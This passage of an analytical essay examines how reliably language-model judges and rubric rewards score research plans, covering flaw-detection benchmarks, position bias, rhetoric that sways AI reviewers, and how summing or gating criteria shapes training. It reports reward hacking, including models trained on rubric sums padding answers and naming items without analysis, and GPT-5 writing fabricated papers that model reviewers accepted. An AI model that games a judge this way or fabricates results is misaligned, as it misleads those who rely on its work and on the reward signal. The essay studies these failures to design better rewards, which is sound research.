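Language models, mainly the one that had made the edits, then checked each pair. To pass, the edit had to change the experiment someone would run, a reader had to be able to recognize the flaw without the original paper, and the wording could not reveal which version was edited.

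The flaws fall into eight categories, the largest being confounded comparisons. The final quiz would count as a measurement mismatch, where the measure doesn't fit the claim. In 7.8% of pairs, the experiment relies on a theorem whose conditions no longer hold, and in 2.8% a method uses information it shouldn't have, such as the test answers. No category is specifically for small samples or unfalsifiable hypotheses, so the results are weak evidence of how judges weigh those.

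Finally, Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models got right, which left 1,858 pairs. The remaining flaws are therefore harder to detect than average, so a model's score does not estimate how often it would choose correctly between ordinary plans.

### How reliable the labels are

Each original design has to be better than its edited version, but it doesn't have to be perfect. To check this, people with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair. Each reviewer saw the differences highlighted and chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original. The reviewer then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and consequential.

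| Strong models that chose the original in both orders | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs reviewed | Flaw judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 290 | 79 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 93% |

Weighting these rates by the number of pairs in each row gives an estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%. But a third of the reviewed pairs that all three models missed had no clear and consequential flaw. Reviewers often considered the edit a legitimate alternative or a trade-off, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are reasonable disagreements.

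Even 86% may be too high. Before learning the answer, reviewers preferred the original in 123 pairs and the edited version in 73. They later accepted the flaw as valid in 46 of those 73. They may have recognized something they had missed once it was explained, or they may have deferred to the published design. Ebadian and colleagues warn against using the first choices to measure human ability, since the sample contains many hard pairs and reviewers could answer "unclear". Still, the choices suggest that people also find it hard to weigh a flaw.

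### The effect of order

Each model saw every pair twice, with the designs in opposite orders, and got credit only if it chose the original both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but declined to answer some of the others. (Anthropic makes both models, and two of the four researchers work there.)

Because some pairs are mislabelled, even a perfect judge couldn't realistically score 100%. If the labels on 14% of pairs are arbitrary, a perfect judge would agree with about half of those labels and score about 93%. Opus 5's score is therefore closer to the maximum than it appears, though Opus 5 still makes many real mistakes.

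Older models depended much more on the order in which the two designs appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. On 871 of the 1,858 pairs, it chose the original in one order and the flawed version in the other. Most models that were right in only one order were right when the original came first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

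Another model read 8,781 explanations from cases where one of these models had been right in only one order. In 85.5% of them (92% for Opus 4.6), the explanation identified the planted flaw and gave the correct reason it mattered. So the models weren't just picking whichever design came first. They could correctly explain what was wrong with a design and still prefer it when the two designs swapped places.

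This is good evidence that a model that can recognize a flaw may still reach the wrong verdict. It doesn't show how often a model detected the flaw and discounted it, because the audit left out the explanations for wrong choices. In some of those cases, the model may have missed the flaw on the second reading.

Repeating a comparison in the same order wouldn't expose a judge's preference for one position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on general tasks and found two that had severe position bias but gave highly consistent answers when asked again.

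### Scoring one design at a time

Most rubric rewards use pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one response at a time. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models mark mathematics, lists reward modelling and rubric-based grading among the main applications of pointwise scoring. Goel and colleagues' judge also assesses each plan without comparing it with the other seven in its group. The pointwise results from Ebadian and colleagues are therefore the ones closest to what happens in training.

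For this test, models scored both designs in each of 1,000 pairs on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions described each range of scores. For example, a design with a substantial threat to its validity, such as confounded conditions, belonged between 30 and 49. Each model scored every design three times. It got full credit for a pair if the original design had the higher average score, and half credit if the averages were equal.

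Opus 5 again scored highest, at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Guessing would score 50%. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than it had when choosing between the same designs side by side.

A judge would also score 68.8% if it recognized the flaw in about 38% of pairs and guessed on the rest. If its errors were random, that accuracy could be enough for training, which averages over thousands of plans. But a consistent bias toward something else, such as confident wording, wouldn't average out and could outweigh a weak preference for soundness.

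Ebadian and colleagues also tried giving the judge a fixed rubric written for each item, which "did not close the gap" with paired comparison. This finding bears most directly on rubric rewards, but they mention it only in passing and don't report who or what wrote the rubrics, whether the writer knew the flaw, or what the judges scored with them. Those details matter because a criterion that the exam must be independent of the program would catch the switch to the final quiz, while a criterion that the plan must name its outcome measure would not. The finding shows that tailoring a rubric to an experiment isn't enough by itself, but not how much a good rubric could help.

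### Whether training should compare plans instead

If judges do better with pairs, a training program could have them compare plans. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) recommends this for ranking researchers' applications to use shared scientific instruments, on the grounds that choosing between two proposals is easier than giving one an absolute score. But comparing every pair takes many more judgments. *N* plans form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of eight needs 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders, instead of eight separate scores. The 6,400 plans in Goel and colleagues' training, in groups of eight, would need 44,800 comparisons with both orders.

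The benefit may also shrink when the plans aren't nearly identical. Putting an original next to its edited copy shows the judge which sentence to think about. Eight plans for testing a tutoring program would differ in almost every sentence, so comparing them wouldn't direct attention to the flaw. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers improved where the scores fell on the scale, but not the order of the papers. That improvement helps little in training, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average score.

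Comparing two answers can make a judge easier to mislead than scoring each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges like but that don't improve an answer. These distractors reversed about 35% of paired preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

Both sets of results could arise because, when two answers are close in quality, a small difference can tip a comparison, whether it is a real flaw or an irrelevant feature that appeals to the judge. Either kind of difference changes an absolute score less. Ebadian and colleagues kept irrelevant differences to a minimum, so their pairs show the benefit of this sensitivity with little of the harm. A model in training, however, could add as many irrelevant features as the judge rewarded.

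### Model designs and expert designs

When judges score complete designs that differ in many ways, their scores can be far from experts' ratings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABGEN*, asked 18 models to design ablation studies for published research on language processing. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5, and GPT-4.1-mini did the same with access to the original researchers' study. Two experts also wrote designs, which the human raters scored without knowing their source.

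| Author of the design | Soundness, model judge | Soundness, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4.39 | 4.11 |
| o4-mini | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.28 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.03 | 3.49 |

The judge rated the best model slightly above the experts, while the human raters rated it well below them. The comparison is rough because the experts completed only 20 tasks each, and the judge and human raters scored the models on different sets of tasks.

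"Soundness" here meant that a design was consistent, unambiguous and clear enough to replicate. A design can meet this definition and still compare the wrong things. So the judge had trouble even with qualities that should be easier to assess than whether a design supports its claim.

For each task, Zhao and colleagues also calculated how well a judge's scores for the 18 models' designs correlated with the human scores, then averaged the correlations over the tasks. Training requires something similar, since a judge has to rank several attempts at one goal. For soundness, the average correlation was 0.19 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.38 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the 14 judges tested. A correlation of 0.19 means that the judge's scores account for less than 4% of the variation in the human scores. All these judges are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones would probably do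 better.

Judges may simply like the way models write. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave model-written papers an average score of 6.21 and human-written ones 5.94. The model-written papers could have been better, but the human ratings that Zhao and colleagues collected make this explanation unlikely for the ablation studies.

### What judges mistake for soundness

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' explanations to find out why they preferred flawed designs. The researchers don't report how common each error was, but several would matter in training.

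Models sometimes treated detail as rigour, as in the case where one preferred a design with a small information leak because it disclosed the leak. They also treated common practice as evidence of validity. One model credited a flawed design for following "common practice in visual RL", a branch of reinforcement learning. But common use doesn't make a method sound, just as comparing two existing classes isn't sound merely because schools often do it.

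Other models repeated the flawed design's justification. If the edited tutoring plan included the justification that the program's quiz "matches what pupils have studied", a judge might give this as a reason to use the quiz, although it is what makes the comparison unfair. Models also listed problems with both designs without identifying which problem would invalidate the conclusion. In one case, a model criticized a design for excluding failed attempts from its results, then praised the same exclusion when the designs appeared in the other order.

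Length alone doesn't seem to explain the preference for detail. Norman and colleagues found very little bias towards longer answers in any of their 21 judges, though they used general tasks and a single rubric. Padding the tutoring plan would therefore probably do little to win a judge's preference, but we still need to know what kind of detail would.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this by changing how one source in a conversation supported its claim. In one scenario, four people disagree about what share of a company's customers will stay, and a model has to give its own estimate. The analyst might state a bare figure, describe a suitable method, add valid statistics, or add statistics that the method could never produce. In other versions, the analyst describes a technically impressive method that doesn't suit the question. Pradhan and Goley measured the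 analyst's influence as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources. An influence of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst.

In one example, the others said about 82%, and the analyst said 49% with a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A study of 2,400 customers should have given an interval about 4 points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the interval was suspiciously narrow but still estimated between 52% and 55%, which gives the analyst an influence of roughly 0.86.

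This pattern held across six models and three subjects. When nobody else agreed with the analyst, adding impossible statistics to a suitable method raised the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Models recognized the narrow interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. Within the conversation, the five models with visible reasoning questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and even then they endorsed the analyst about half to three quarters of the time.

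The unsuitable jargon was much less persuasive. When asked which source was most credible, five of the six models chose the analyst in 26% to 37% of cases if the method didn't suit the question, compared with at least 76% if a suitable method came with impossible numbers. Technical vocabulary therefore has to sound appropriate to the problem to persuade them. In the tutoring plan, "we will use a mixed-effects model to account for differences between classes" sounds like the right statistical method. But with one class per group, no such model can separate the effect of the program from the effect of the class, so the sentence would make the plan more convincing without making it sounder.

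Pradhan and Goley asked models to estimate quantities, not to judge designs. Studies of paper reviews are closer in that respect, and they find that wording changes scores even when researchers try to keep the science the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote 120 conference submissions in 12 ways and had five models review them. These are the average changes in the overall score compared with the original papers:

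| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confidence about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Technical language had a small effect, and sophisticated vocabulary had almost none. Emphasizing the results had the largest effect, but a research plan has no results to emphasize. Any plan can still sound confident and make broad claims. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered the average score by 1.36 points but didn't consistently make them less sensitive to rhetoric. The lower scores would largely cancel out within a training group, so persuasive wording would keep its advantage.

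*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also found that confident wording consistently improved reviews. It had six model reviewers assess confident and cautious versions of 504 papers. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, against 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions, so the reviewers may have penalized heavy hedging more than they rewarded confidence. A penalty for hedging could still affect plans, since a model would have to hedge to state the limits of its design honestly.

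### Warnings that don't lower the score

Reviewers sometimes object to a paper and recommend accepting it anyway. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run, using tactics such as inventing large improvements, choosing weak methods for comparison, or adding precise p-values and tidy tables. Three older OpenAI models reviewed the papers. A paper counted as accepted if its average score was at least 7, a threshold chosen so that the models would accept about 32% of real submissions, the conference's own acceptance rate.

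The reviewers accepted 67% of the papers that claimed large, invented improvements and 53.5% of those with a display of statistics. They accepted 32% of the papers with selective comparisons, which is no more than the rate for real submissions. Some of the tactics' success may come from GPT-5's ability to write a competent paper.

Many accepted papers had drawn warnings. When o3 raised an integrity concern about a paper that used the statistical display tactic, it still gave the paper an acceptable score 52% of the time. For the other tactics, the rate was 26% to 41%. The rates for o4-mini were higher, often 100%, but they are based on only a handful of papers because it raised so few concerns.

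Jiang and colleagues then required reviewers to check for fabrication. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew a warning from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct. Even so, the scores were evidently independent of the warnings.

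The warnings weren't very selective. With the added check, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, a difference of 37 percentage points. When detecting fabrication was its only task, it flagged 98% and 84%, a difference of 14 points. If each warning reduced a paper's reward by the same amount, the judge that flagged more papers would provide the weaker training signal.

Fabrication is different from bad design, because an invented study may describe an excellent method, and a reviewer can't tell from the text whether anyone ran the experiment. The separation between comment and score does apply to research plans. A rubric judge can write that the two teachers are a serious problem and still mark "includes an appropriate comparison group" as met.

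### Telling the judge what to look for

Ebadian and colleagues tested whether hints help models give flaws more weight. They tried several changes to the instructions with Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 896 pairs that at least one of three strong models had missed.

Models chose the sounder design more often when told that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and naming the flaw's category produced the largest further gain. They also did better when given three separate reviews of each design, with objections sorted into critical, notable and minor, and no mention of a planted flaw. The reviews especially helped Opus 4.7, which did best with all the hints and reviews combined. Gemini did not improve further once it knew the category.

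Part of the improvement may be luck, since models had recently got these pairs wrong and a second attempt would correct some mistakes even without a hint. But the differences between the hints suggest that the models already had much of the knowledge and needed help applying it.

A judge can't receive the most useful hints during training, because nobody knows what is wrong with a new plan. The person who edited the tutoring exam knows that the measure is the problem, but a rubric writer who hasn't seen the plan doesn't know whether to warn about the measure, the teachers or the sample, or whether the plan has any serious flaw. Telling the judge that every plan has one would encourage it to find fault with sound plans. If it checked every plan for all eight categories instead, false alarms would accumulate, as they would with Goel and colleagues' seven guidelines.

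Pradhan and Goley tried an even more specific checklist, which named the exact statistical checks that would expose the impossible numbers. It reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 by 0.39, but also reduced the influence of valid ones by 0.18. They call the result blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh for Opus 4.5 and even harsher for GPT-5.4, where the reductions were 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. For Qwen 32B, the checklist increased the influence of both kinds. A checklist can help a capable judge distinguish good evidence from bad, but this one had an unusual advantage because its writers knew the errors in advance.

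Letting the judge reason for longer is another option that requires no knowledge of the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues found that every model whose reasoning effort they could adjust did better with more reasoning, though the gains diminished. Using a better model helped more, and Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their highest. Extra reasoning may therefore not make up for using a small judge to save money in training.

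Separate reviews look like the most practical of the hints, because a training program could request them for any plan. Three reviews and a final verdict would take four model calls, instead of one for a single judgment. But Ebadian and colleagues report the benefit only for paired comparisons, and the reviewers would still have to recognize which objections are critical. If they listed the two teachers as a minor concern, the final judge would base its verdict on that mistake.

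## How verdicts are combined into a reward

Training uses one score per plan, so a rule must combine the judge's verdicts into that score. The third premise in the case for rubric rewards is that sounder plans get higher scores, which can be false even when every verdict is correct.

### Two tutoring plans

Suppose a rubric for the tutoring study has ten equally weighted criteria. The decisive criterion is that the design can separate the program's effect from the teacher's. The other nine require equal practice time, a rule for pupils who miss lessons, a definition of readiness fixed in advance, one main outcome, a planned analysis, a stated result that would count against the hypothesis, a pilot test, a timetable and a plan for storing the data.

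One plan compares two classes with different teachers, which fails one of the ten criteria, so it scores 0.9. Another randomly assigns 24 classes but leaves out the pilot test, the timetable and the data storage, so it scores 0.7. The first plan scores higher even though it cannot show whether the program works and the school could fix the second in an afternoon.

If a group of eight contains four confounded plans and four randomized ones, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Each confounded plan then has an advantage of +1 and each randomized plan has an advantage of −1, so training moves the model towards confounded designs even though the judge made no mistakes. This is called compensation, where a plan recovers the reward it lost on a decisive criterion by meeting easier ones.

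### Other ways to combine verdicts

Here is how the same two plans fare under the equal sum and five alternatives.

| Rule | Confounded plan | Randomized plan |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Weight of 5 on the decisive criterion | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Penalty of 5 for a confound | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gate on the decisive criterion | 0 | 0.70 |
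| One overall score | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

With a weight of *w* on the decisive criterion and 1 on each of the others, the scores are

$$r_{\text{confounded}} = \frac{9}{9+w} \qquad r_{\text{randomized}} = \frac{6+w}{9+w}$$

The randomized plan scores higher once *w* exceeds 3, the number of items it omits. If it omitted six, *w* would have to exceed 6. Only a weight above 9, more than half of the total, rules out compensation altogether. In Gunjal and colleagues' scheme, four optional criteria at 0.3 each outweigh an essential one at 1.0.

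A criterion's stated weight may also differ from its real influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for those that don't. The criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain. With yes-or-no verdicts, a perfect judge would have a gain of 1 on every criterion. The small judge they examined had an average gain of 0.71, with a standard deviation across criteria of about 0.37. For example, a judge might have a gain of 0.9 for timetables, which are easy to spot, and 0.2 for confounds. A confound criterion with a weight of 5 would then have an influence of 1.0, hardly more than the 0.9 of a timetable criterion with a weight of 1.

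Rescaling the scores to equalize the gains didn't help. Even when the rescaling used correct labels, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% with the judge's raw scores to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's random errors. A ranking counts as correct here if responses that meet more criteria rank higher. The confounded tutoring plan should rank first by that standard, so these results concern noise in the verdicts and don't address compensation.

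A negative criterion subtracts points when a named fault is present. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how rubric rewards affect medical advice, gives the usual formula, which divides by the positive weights alone and cuts off scores outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

If the decisive criterion becomes a penalty of *p*, the confounded plan scores (9 − *p*)/9 and the randomized one 6/9, so *p* also has to exceed 3 for the randomized plan to score higher. A penalty lets the rubric writer name a fault directly, but a plan can still offset it by satisfying extra items, as it can with a missed criterion.

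Grouped criteria earn credit only together. If group *k* has a total weight of *W<sub>k</sub>*, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The items in the table fall into three groups. The first contains the teacher, practice time, absences and readiness, the second contains the outcome, analysis and falsifying result, and the third contains the three practical items. The confounded plan loses four points and the randomized plan loses three. The randomized plan's narrow win depends on keeping the practical items together. If each group contained one of them, the randomized plan would score 0 and the confounded plan would score at least 0.6.

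*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies in a graph of the rubric and lowers a criterion's score when one it depends on fails. A planned comparison of the two classes' averages would then earn little if the classes weren't comparable. A person or a model must first work out the dependencies.

A gate sets the whole reward to zero if the plan fails an essential criterion:

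$$r = g \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any essential criterion fails} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate for questions about images because a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". Its gate also gives zero to a response that only partly satisfies two or more essential criteria. Across three sets of training data, the method beat ordinary training on checkable answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks. The method also changed how the judge checks each criterion, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

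Other systems differ in how much a gate cancels. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which also concerns images, a confirmed pitfall removes credit for both the answer and the positive criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, a response that breaks a non-negotiable rule loses credit on only one dimension of the rubric. Goel and colleagues' guidelines work like an even smaller gate, since a violation cancels credit for only a single criterion.

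Finally, the judge can read the whole list and give the plan a single mark *s* out of ten, so that *r* = *s*/10. No formula then determines how far timetables and pilot tests can make up for a confound. The judge can treat the same fault as fatal in one plan and minor in another, which is sometimes right. It can also call a fault serious but barely lower the mark, as the models that reviewed fabricated papers did.

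### Why training favours the easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several of these rules by training two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions. It scored their answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

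When the reward was a weighted sum, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the information that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion was that the referral should not be buried in a long answer.

The explanation starts from the expected reward. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the model meets criterion *j*, a sum gives

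$$E[r] = \frac{\sum_j w_j p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With ten equal criteria, raising any *p<sub>j</sub>* by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected reward, however hard the criterion is. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs urgent care takes clinical reasoning, while a reminder to drink water takes almost none. If both have the same weight, the objective doesn't favour improvement on the harder one. The researchers point out that this describes the objective and doesn't prove what training will produce.

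Grouping changes the incentive. If the model meets the criteria in a group independently of one another, then

$$\frac{\partial E[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

The tutoring group of four criteria has 0.4 of the weight. If the model meets each of the three easy criteria 90% of the time and the hard one, separating program from teacher, 10% of the time, then raising the probability of meeting an easy criterion increases the expected reward by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.03, per unit of probability. For the hard criterion, the increase is 0.4 × 0.9³, or 0.29. Under the equal sum, it is 0.1 for either.

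The study's own method, protocol-level rubrics, has a language model sort 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that forfeits the group's points whatever else the answer contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that failed the first group, which covers recognizing the emergency, could still earn 174 of 233 points, or 0.75, so points from other groups can still largely compensate for a failed one.

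Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded the average change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
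| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for empty mentions, and the failure clauses heavily penalized the needless test. But deleting the most important advice lowered the reward only slightly under any of the rules. Perhaps the untrained answers had often failed the relevant group already, so the deletion couldn't lower that group's score further. Whatever the reason, a reward for research plans would be of little use if removing random assignment lowered it by only two points.

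### Changing only the combination

The study's main experiment kept the medical criteria fixed and varied how they produced a reward. Each figure is an average over three training runs of the 4B model, except the figure for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with critical criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
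| Sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Reweighting tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed formatting and duplicate items, but it didn't help. This fits the arithmetic above, since three ordinary criteria can still offset one critical criterion. Shorter answers didn't help much either, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, and using the overall score recovered slightly more. The pattern was the same at 8B, with 29.5 for the sum, 45.8 for protocol-level rubrics and 47.6 for the overall score.

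This is good evidence that the way verdicts are combined matters, though the control doesn't fully isolate that effect. The judge gave one verdict on each group, rather than separate verdicts for a program to multiply, so grouping changed the judge's task as well as the arithmetic. Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak judges often credit a compound criterion when a response meets only part of it, so multiplying separate verdicts might work better than the grouped judgment did.

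Every reward in the table also left the model well below its starting score on appropriateness. The researchers attribute this to scores still being added across groups, which lets one group compensate for another. Their single-group version casts doubt on this, because it had no other group to compensate with and still ended at 36.9. Bias in the judge may be a better explanation, and no way of combining verdicts can remove a bias that affects all of them. Before training, on 27.5% of all the doctors' criteria, a judge from the same family as the reward judge passed the model's answers and the evaluation judge failed them. After training with a sum, that share was between 44% and 46%.

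Imitation did much better. Training the 4B model to copy the highest-scoring of six answers, as graded by a rubric, raised its appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about equal to that of protocol-level rubrics. The rubrics were evidently good enough for selecting good answers from an existing set, which puts less optimization pressure on them than training a model to maximize the score.

Science questions are closer to research plans, and the way verdicts were combined mattered less for them. Training with a sum lowered a more general appropriateness score by 11.2 points. Grouping the unchanged criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5. The science criteria required real derivations, so merely naming an item did not raise the reward, but adding correct, unrequested material still did. The resulting answers were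 more repetitive and fitted the user's situation less well, though they addressed the main request as often as before. Appropriateness differs from soundness, since a padded plan can still describe a good experiment.

The scores come from a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote the protocol-level rubrics. On the doctors' criteria, it agreed with doctors almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). For complex responses, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. A judge from another company, GPT-5.6-luna, also scored all three alternatives higher than the sum, but it scored protocol-level rubrics slightly lower than plain grouping and the overall score. In medicine, then, most of the benefit seems to come from no longer scoring each criterion alone, and little from the rewriting.

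### A benchmark with fatal flaws

Gates already exist for experimental designs. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a benchmark built from 300 machine-learning papers. A model reads a paper's research questions, related work and method, then plans the experiments without seeing the originals. GPT-5.2 scores each of six sections of the plan from 0 to 5: the main experiment, ablation studies, further analyses, datasets, baselines and metrics. A section gets zero if it contains a fatal flaw, which the benchmark calls a redline.

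| Model, without web search | Total out of 30 | Plans with a redline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18.62 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.22 | 1.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.62 | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.92 | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.05 | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.65 | 3.3% |
| Grok-4 | 12.55 | 5.3% |

Newer models would probably do better, and GPT-5.2 graded its own plans as well as the others. A workflow that chose datasets and baselines before designing the experiments raised GPT-5.2's score to 20.47. Adding only web search lowered that score to 16.77 and nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's redline rate to 14%.

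Kimi-K2 came third despite having the most redlines. A redline sets its section's score to zero, which removes at most 5 of the 30 points, so a plan with a worthless main experiment could in principle still score 25. The zero prevents good work in the same section from offsetting a fatal flaw, but high scores in the other five sections still can.

The three redlines are inventing a dataset or baseline, choosing a metric that can't suit the task, and ignoring a stated constraint. None concerns confounding or statistical power, so a tutoring plan with two real classes, a suitable exam and a feasible budget would trigger no redline. The scoring guide lists confounded variables as a reason to give an ablation study zero, but it has no equivalent for the main experiment, where the tutoring plan's fault would lie. The guide doesn't cover sample size or repeated runs.

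One of the benchmark's examples shows the gap. The paper proposed a new way to train a model that writes songs. Qwen3-Max's plan left out the training and only evaluated finished systems, which could not test the claims about the new method. The plan got 1 out of 5 for its main experiment, 9 out of 30 overall, and no redline.

To check the judge, Liu and colleagues had a human expert score plans for 60 tasks. Agreement on the six sections ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 on a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. This is high for judgments of experimental design, but the researchers had revised the judge's instructions wherever its scores differed from the human ones, until agreement was high enough. The figures apparently come from the same 60 tasks, so agreement on new ones may be lower. Redlines are too rare to affect the figures much, so the figures are also little evidence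 of agreement on redlines.

### The cost of gates

A single mistaken failure at a gate gives a sound plan a score of zero. If a judge wrongly fails a sound plan at each gate with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the plan passes all *G* gates with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*G*</sup>. With three gates and a 10% error rate, 27% of sound plans would score zero. With ten gates, 65% would. These percentages would be lower if the errors tended to fall on the same plans.

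Even so, three gates could improve the ranking of the two tutoring plans. The randomized plan would pass all three 73% of the time and score 0.7 when it does, for an average of 0.51. If the judge catches the confound 70% of the time, the confounded plan passes all three gates with probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 24%. When it passes, it scores a full 1.0, because the judge has also credited it with the decisive criterion, so its average is 0.24. The confounded plan would score higher on average if the judge caught fewer than 37% of confounds. Gates therefore do little to make up for a weak judge, because a weak judge is the most likely to pass the plans they should stop.

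Gates can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If all eight plans for a question score zero, every reward equals the average and no plan has an advantage. With a perfect judge and a model that avoids the confound 5% of the time, this happens on 66% of questions (0.95<sup>8</sup>). If the model avoids the confound 20% of the time, it happens on 17%. The single-group version of the protocol-level rubric had a similar problem: rewards were identical in about two thirds of its groups.

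When exactly one plan passes, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, whatever its score, and each of the others gets about −0.4. The large advantage is useful if the plan is sound. If it passed because the judge overlooked a confound, training reinforces the mistake more strongly than it would with most summed rewards.

A softer gate might halve the score of a flawed plan instead of cancelling it. The two tutoring plans would then score 0.45 and 0.70, which is the right order. But in a group where every plan is confounded, halving has no effect on training, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation and the factor cancels. The confounded plan with the most extras would again have the largest advantage. A hard gate gives no training signal in such a group, which is arguably better than teaching the model to add extras to a confounded design. Instead of softening the gate, training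 could start with questions where the model sometimes produces a sound plan, and add harder ones as it improves.

### Fatal flaws and trade-offs

A gate is appropriate for a flaw that nothing else in the plan can make up for. One way to check is to imagine the same design with unlimited pupils, perfect records and the best possible analysis. If the result still couldn't distinguish the claim from a plausible alternative, the flaw is fatal. The two-class study fails this test, and so does a hypothesis that counts pupils as ready only when they improve.

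Whether equal practice time should be a gate depends on the claim being tested. Such a gate would suit a study of the program's feedback, but it would reject sound plans to test whether adding the program to ordinary lessons raises scores.

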